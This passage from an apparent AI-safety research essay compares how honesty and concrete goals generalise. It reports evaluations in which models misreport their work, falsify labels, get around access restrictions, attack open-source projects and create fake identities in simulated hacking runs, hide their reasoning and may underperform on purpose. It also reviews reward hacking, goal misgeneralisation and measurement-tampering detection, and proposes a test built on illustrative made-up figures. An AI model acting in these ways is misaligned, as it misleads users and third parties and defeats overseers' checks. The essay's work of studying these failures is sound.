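In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra, such as by claiming to have run checks it hadn't. In another test, where the model needed a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI also reran more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Minor problems fell from 19.5% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% with Astra, with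 decreases in deception and concealed uncertainty.

OpenAI says it built several of the tests after it finished training Astra, so the results are less likely to come from training on the same material. The clearest examples measure obedience to restrictions rather than honesty. In one, Astra tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

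Apollo Research found an even larger difference when the models labelled data for research into the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misconduct little evidence either way.

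The awareness of being tested that Astra puts into words can't explain much of the improvement. Suppose Astra mentioned being tested in half of the labelling runs and falsified labels only in the other half. Its falsification rate in that half would be 0.34%, still about a hundred times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Similarly, when OpenAI left out all of its staff's coding tasks where either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had 57% fewer serious problems. But if Astra was also aware of being tested without saying so, that could explain all of the improvement.

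That possibility is harder to dismiss for Astra than for earlier models, because its written reasoning is less informative. When OpenAI told models to control their reasoning in some way, such as by avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 61% of the time in reasoning of a given length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 2% for the model before that. Astra could fill its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk and still answer a history question correctly. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that the company would probably not notice if Astra secretly did badly on purpose. An OpenAI monitoring researcher said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety-related tasks it doesn't like.

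Astra's honesty also seems to depend on who it is dealing with. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where the internet appeared accessible. In some runs Astra went beyond the exercise, attacking open-source software projects and creating fake identities to deceive their developers. It took actions like these in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission first. A model can therefore be fairly open with its user while trying to give other people false beliefs, which makes it dishonest in the sense used here. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour.

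Anthropic's reports, which cover alignment in general and not only honesty, show no obvious decline in its stronger models. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. It found Mythos 5 roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning properties. The models' awareness of being tested complicates these results too. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that the model voiced such awareness more often than other recent Claude models.

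These comparisons show that a more capable model can do better on honesty tests than a less capable one. They don't show that honesty persists as a model becomes more capable. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in more than capability, because OpenAI trained it with new alignment methods at every stage, from choosing the data to scoring its answers. Soares asks what happens when an AI's abilities grow without a matching correction to its goals.

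The next version of Astra came somewhat closer to that. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

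Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing one. More pressure to finish could also lead a model to overstep its instructions and to claim success when it has failed, so the improvement and the deception could have the same cause. OpenAI is still investigating, and the reports don't give rates, so the decline could be small. But it suggests honesty on these tests can get worse from one version of a model to the next, even when the company is training for it.

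OpenAI caught the problem before release because its testers could compare what the model said with what it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same underlying model and reward the right behaviour in further training. This may well restore the model's scores, but rewarding honest reports when testers can check them could also teach the model to recognise when its reports can be checked.

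## What experiment would compare the two goals directly?

Researchers have trained language models to be honest, but nobody appears to have trained similar models to make diamonds and then tested both the same way. The closest experiments on physical goals used agents in simple simulated worlds, and the best known are several years old.

### Agents that learned the wrong physical goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents mostly ignored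 it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging enemies on the way.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained by another method did learn to go for the coin. It had continued to learn in the new levels, but without any information about rewards there.

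More varied training also helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. More variation was needed in a maze, where a mouse had learned to run to the top right corner instead of to the cheese. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, but the mouse kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

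*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a reason why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose only one training level in 1,000 puts the coin somewhere other than the end of the level. An agent that always runs to the end then earns about 99.9% of the best possible average reward, so training does little to correct it. The paper proposes finding the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible, and training on those more often. But this relies on the reward being correct in the unusual levels. The game can reward the agent correctly because the program tracks where the coin is, whereas people rewarding a diamond-maker would also reward fakes they couldn't detect.

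In CoinRun, one part of the agent chose actions and another estimated how much reward lay ahead, and the two parts learned different proxies for the coin. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers let the character pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. This looks more like Soares's tangle of badly integrated parts than like a single wrong goal.

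Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected more examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the AI is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. In one game, agents had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem.

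Another example closely resembles a reporter that imitates people. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trained with a partner that knew it. When the researchers replaced that partner with one that used the wrong order, the agent still followed. The agent could observe that it was losing points, but it had learned to copy its partner rather than use that information.

Goals that involve only words can go wrong too. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model, ten conversations in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then worked out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. These experiments show that AIs can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, but they don't show that this happens more often with physical goals.

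### Agents that pursue the measurement

Developers usually score coding agents by running automatic tests on the code, but an agent can pass the tests without doing the task. Recent work studies what happens when agents can earn reward this way.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues built in 2025. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent must break a rule to pass them all. Another benchmark, EvilGenie, uses hidden tests and checks whether agents edit the test files. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that EvilGenie found more cheating on ambiguous tasks whose checks were faulty.

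The same paper reports a software version of swapping the diamond for a fake. Agents were setting up programs that needed certain components, and when a component was missing, some made up a replacement so the checks would pass. Telling them not to do this made it less common but did not prevent it, and some agents broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small.

An agent can pick up such habits from very few examples, or developers can pass them on without noticing. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can either solve a puzzle or tamper with a file so that the puzzle counts as solved. A more advanced model wrote example solutions for training and cheated in 1.2% of them without being asked to. Developers who kept every example that passed the check would have kept these too.

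An agent that invents a component has failed at its task and given its user a false impression. These failures are therefore as much evidence of difficulty with honesty as with physical goals, even though the agents were given tasks to complete.

### Christiano's test of honesty

In 2021 Christiano proposed a direct test of honesty in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The test starts with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Developers then train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. The questions might cover grammar, the meanings of words, and tone. The developers give feedback only on the first two, as if they had a grammar book and a dictionary but no way to judge tone, and then test the model on tone.

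The model must have some information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The experiment tests whether its answers reflect that information. Bilingual speakers can grade the answers, and Christiano suggests comparing them with those of a similar model that did get feedback on tone. The comparison helps show whether the first model lacks the information or has it and fails to report it. He uses only a few kinds of question because he thinks people will face only a few big jumps in difficulty, such as from questions they can answer with careful thought to questions they never get right.

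Christiano guessed that this simple version would fail. He thought it would be more likely to work if developers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can still tell that "en colère means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question "Is the author angry or sad?" Rewarding plausibility would discourage answers like that, leaving models that either tell the truth or make things up convincingly, and telling the truth might be easier to learn. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at perhaps 50%.

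A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the probability of a negative result at over 80%. Rewarding plausible answers tends to produce answers that are plausible but wrong, and the commenter thought a model could pass the checks at any level of accuracy from complete honesty to frequent error. Christiano replied that a model needs to understand what people mean by the terms to stay consistent as more checks are added, and that honesty then becomes much more likely.

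He thought a model that learned to make things up convincingly would seriously challenge the most optimistic views of alignment, while success should eventually make pessimists less worried. But he expected that models of that time would probably fail for ordinary reasons, which researchers could study straight away, rather than by telling people what they wanted to hear. He also worried that success might come too easily, because human writing already contains honest answers about French. A better test might use an AI that plays Go or StarCraft and has never read about the game.

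Wang and colleagues used a similar structure when they trained on confessions, leaving out the situations used in the tests. The training partly succeeded, which supports neither extreme.

In the same discussion, Christiano gave a reason to expect reports to generalise better than decisions. He said that translating from an AI's model of the world into a person's follows one intended rule in every case, while decisions have no such rule. This is the closest the debate comes to an argument that honesty is easier than a practical goal. But it is weaker for diamonds than for decisions in general, because "choose the plan that leads to the most diamond" is also one rule. His proposal can't test the idea, because the AI in it learns only to answer questions.

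### Real diamonds and faked sensors

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the SmartVault into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They wrote short programs in which a list called a vault starts out containing a diamond. Lines of code for a robber and a protector then change the vault, and three simulated sensors check its shine, its hardness and whether its description includes the word "Diamond". A robber might replace the diamond with a hard rock, while other code makes the shine and the description look right.

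The researchers gave a language model 5,000 programs in which the sensors were always right and 20,000 in which they might be wrong. In 10% of the 20,000, all three sensors showed a diamond that wasn't there. The model learned to predict the sensors, and the researchers tried to turn it into a detector that scores real diamonds higher than fakes, without telling it which were which.

Their most successful method uses cases where tampering partly failed. If only one or two of the three sensors show a diamond, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to tell programs that produce these mixed readings from the trusted ones, and hoped it would also recognise tampering that made all three sensors show a diamond.

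On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simplest ones. The paper describes these four in some places as almost matching a probe trained with the right answers, but in another as not coming close. Redwood Research's summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, gives the less favourable description.

Results were worse on other datasets. One contained stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit and sometimes fakes a bank's website to fool the auditors. The tampering probe was the best method but was far from perfect, and some probes trained only on trusted stories ranked the fakes above the real successes. In another, the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, and no method did much better than the simplest ones.

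Roger and colleagues think tampering may still be easier to detect than other things an AI knows, because failed attempts leave evidence and because faked readings have to reproduce the normal relationship between the sensors by abnormal means. These advantages come from having several measurements of a concrete outcome, so they would help developers who want honest answers about diamonds as well as those who want diamonds.

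ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggested looking for cases where a model predicts, for an unusual internal reason, that the diamond is safe. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried this on models like those of Mallen and colleagues. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every task and model. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that some detectors got significantly worse when the prompts included names besides Alice and Bob, though the names shouldn't have mattered.

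Two results from 2026 look better but concern different problems. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.98 at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. In *RH-Detect* (2026), the best language models had an AUROC of about 0.96 at spotting cheating. They were nearly perfect at spotting reward tampering and worst at spotting agents that exploited flaws in their environment. Neither result shows that a detector would catch a capable AI that was trying to evade it. Roger and colleagues didn't test this either, because they wrote the tampering themselves and no AI in their experiment gained by escaping detection.

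### Why the existing results can't settle the comparison

These experiments differ in almost everything that might matter:

| | CoinRun agent (2023) | Wang and colleagues' honest models | Roger and colleagues' diamond detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knew before | Nothing | Human writing | Computer code |
| Training for the task | 200 million steps of play | About 10,000 examples | 25,000 short programs |
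| How it learned | By trying actions for reward | By imitating examples | By sorting fixed examples |
| What it had to do | Reach a coin | Answer truthfully | Tell real diamonds from fakes |

If the honest models did better than the CoinRun agent, it might be because they were far more capable and had read millions of descriptions of honesty, while the agent had never encountered the idea of a coin. The agent's reward, however, was never wrong, and label errors can favour a proxy for either goal. The agent was also searching for whatever actions scored best, which exposes flaws in a goal that a model imitating examples might never encounter.

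The scores aren't comparable either. An agent that gets 59% of the coins does barely better than one that ignores them, whereas 59% honesty could be a big improvement for a model that starts at 27%.

### A fair test

A fair test would hold these things constant. The following design is an illustration with made-up numbers.

The experiment could use a simulated workshop with a machine that makes diamonds, a supply of glass, and a camera, a scale and a hardness tester for checking the stones. A plan is a list of instructions for the machines. Some plans make diamonds, some make glass and some interfere with the sensors. The simulation keeps an exact count of the diamonds, but the people who label the examples see only the sensor readings. Researchers train one language model to forecast what the sensors will show after any plan, then copy it. Some copies become reporters, which state how many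 diamonds there will be. The others become makers, which try to increase the number of diamonds.

In the *choice task*, the reporter and the maker see the same pairs of plans. The researchers ask the reporter which plan would leave more diamonds, and ask the maker which plan to carry out. Both get the same 10,000 labels, 1% of which are wrong because nobody detected the fakes. Since only the question differs, any consistent difference between their answers must come from what the model already associates with reporting and choosing, which it learned mainly from human writing.

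In the *job task*, fresh copies do something closer to real work. The maker writes plans, and the reporter predicts how many diamonds each plan will leave. A person counts the diamonds using the sensors, and that count is used as both the maker's reward and the reporter's right answer, so the two still share the same labels and errors. The maker will probably find some plans that fool the sensors, and the researchers discard enough of them to keep the error rate at 1%.

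The next step is to separate appearance from fact, using three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Diamonds made | Diamonds the sensors show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3 |
| Faked | 0 | 5 |
| Hidden | 5 | 0 |

The researchers offer these in pairs and record which plan the reporter gives the higher count and which plan the maker prefers. The pattern of answers shows what each has learned:

| Pair | If it follows the facts | If it follows the sensors | If it avoids tampering |
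|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or faked | Ordinary | Faked | Ordinary |
| Ordinary or hidden | Hidden | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Faked or hidden | Hidden | Faked | No preference |

Without the hidden plans, an AI that merely avoids tampering would seem to care about diamonds. Roger and colleagues left similar cases out of their tests because a detector of either diamonds or tampering would have suited their purpose.

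The test should include only cases the model represents correctly. The researchers could have the original model predict what a chemist would find on crushing the stones a week later. If it correctly predicts glass, it has represented the fake, so a reporter's error in still counting those stones as diamonds can't be explained by missing information alone. Limiting the test to these cases also meets Shah and colleagues' condition that the AI must be capable of achieving the intended goal.

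The researchers can put both goals on one scale by calculating the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that each model recovers, as Mallen and colleagues did for their quirky models. In this experiment, the floor is the score of a copy trained to follow the sensors, and the ceiling is the score of a copy trained on the simulation's true counts. Reporters and makers each need their own floor and ceiling. For example, if reporters score 60%, with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%, they have recovered 62.5% of the gap. If makers score 50% with the same floor and ceiling, they have recovered 50%. The CoinRun agent recovered only about 8%, with the baseline agent's score as the floor and collecting every coin as the ceiling.

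A second measure is how many correctly labelled examples of faked and hidden plans each goal needs. The researchers could replace some of the 10,000 examples with such plans, labelled correctly by the simulation, starting with 10 and working up to 500. If reporters follow the facts after 50 of these examples and makers need 200, honesty is easier to instil in this workshop.

One training run of each kind would prove little, since chance affects which solution training finds. Larger experiments are possible. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from over 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and offers a way to predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows how to build cheating opportunities into a simulated world so that software can reliably record whether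 an agent takes them.

Three variations would help to explain any gap:

- **No human writing.** Repeat the job task with models that have learned only from the workshop.
- **More search.** Give the maker 2, 100 or 10,000 plans to choose from. Also have the reporter count the diamonds for each plan, and carry out the plan with the highest count.
- **A reason to cheat.** Pay the reporter a bonus when its answer gets a plan approved, and pay the maker an equal bonus for saving energy, which faking does.

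The main hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Both goals depend on the same concept of diamond, and little else matters | Reporters and makers recover similar shares throughout |
| Human writing makes honesty easier to learn | Reporters lead in both tasks, but not in models without human writing |
| Reports generalise better because translation follows one rule | Reporters lead in the job task, even without human writing |
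| Searching for high scores causes the failures | Makers do worse as the number of plans grows, and so do plans chosen by reporters' counts |
| Honesty suffers because deception is useful | Reporters lose more than makers when cheating earns a bonus |

Several of these could be true at once. The design needs both tasks because the choice task alone might make the two goals too similar, since a maker that only picks between two plans is hardly pursuing anything. If reporters and makers do equally well at choosing but one group does better at its job, the difference probably comes from how developers train an AI to act and not from the goal itself.

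### What the test could not settle

The workshop contains diamonds because somebody programmed them in, so the researchers can look up the right answer. They could make the model's concepts stranger, such as by letting it observe only individual atoms, but they would still know what counts as a diamond. They couldn't check a reporter's answers about something no person has a concept of. Honesty about stones also wouldn't show that an AI was honest about its own intentions. Roger and colleagues' hope for detecting tampering is similarly limited to concrete outcomes that people could measure if nobody interfered. A model might also recognise the workshop as a test without saying so.

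Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the gap grows or shrinks with ability, but a sudden jump in ability could still break the trend. Shah and colleagues saw a small example in a simulated forest, where an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees and the trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better always increased its reward, so its behaviour fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree. It learned to hold back only after a long period with almost no reward, and it never learned to in a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone. Testing the agent just before it became competent would have given no warning that it would cut down every tree.

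Greater ability doesn't necessarily correct a wrong goal, either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an AI plans using a mistaken idea of what is rewarding, a better model of the world can make the problem worse, because the AI pursues the wrong goal more competently. In the workshop, a maker that had learned to satisfy the sensors would produce better fakes, and a reporter that had learned to imitate people would get better at predicting what they would believe.
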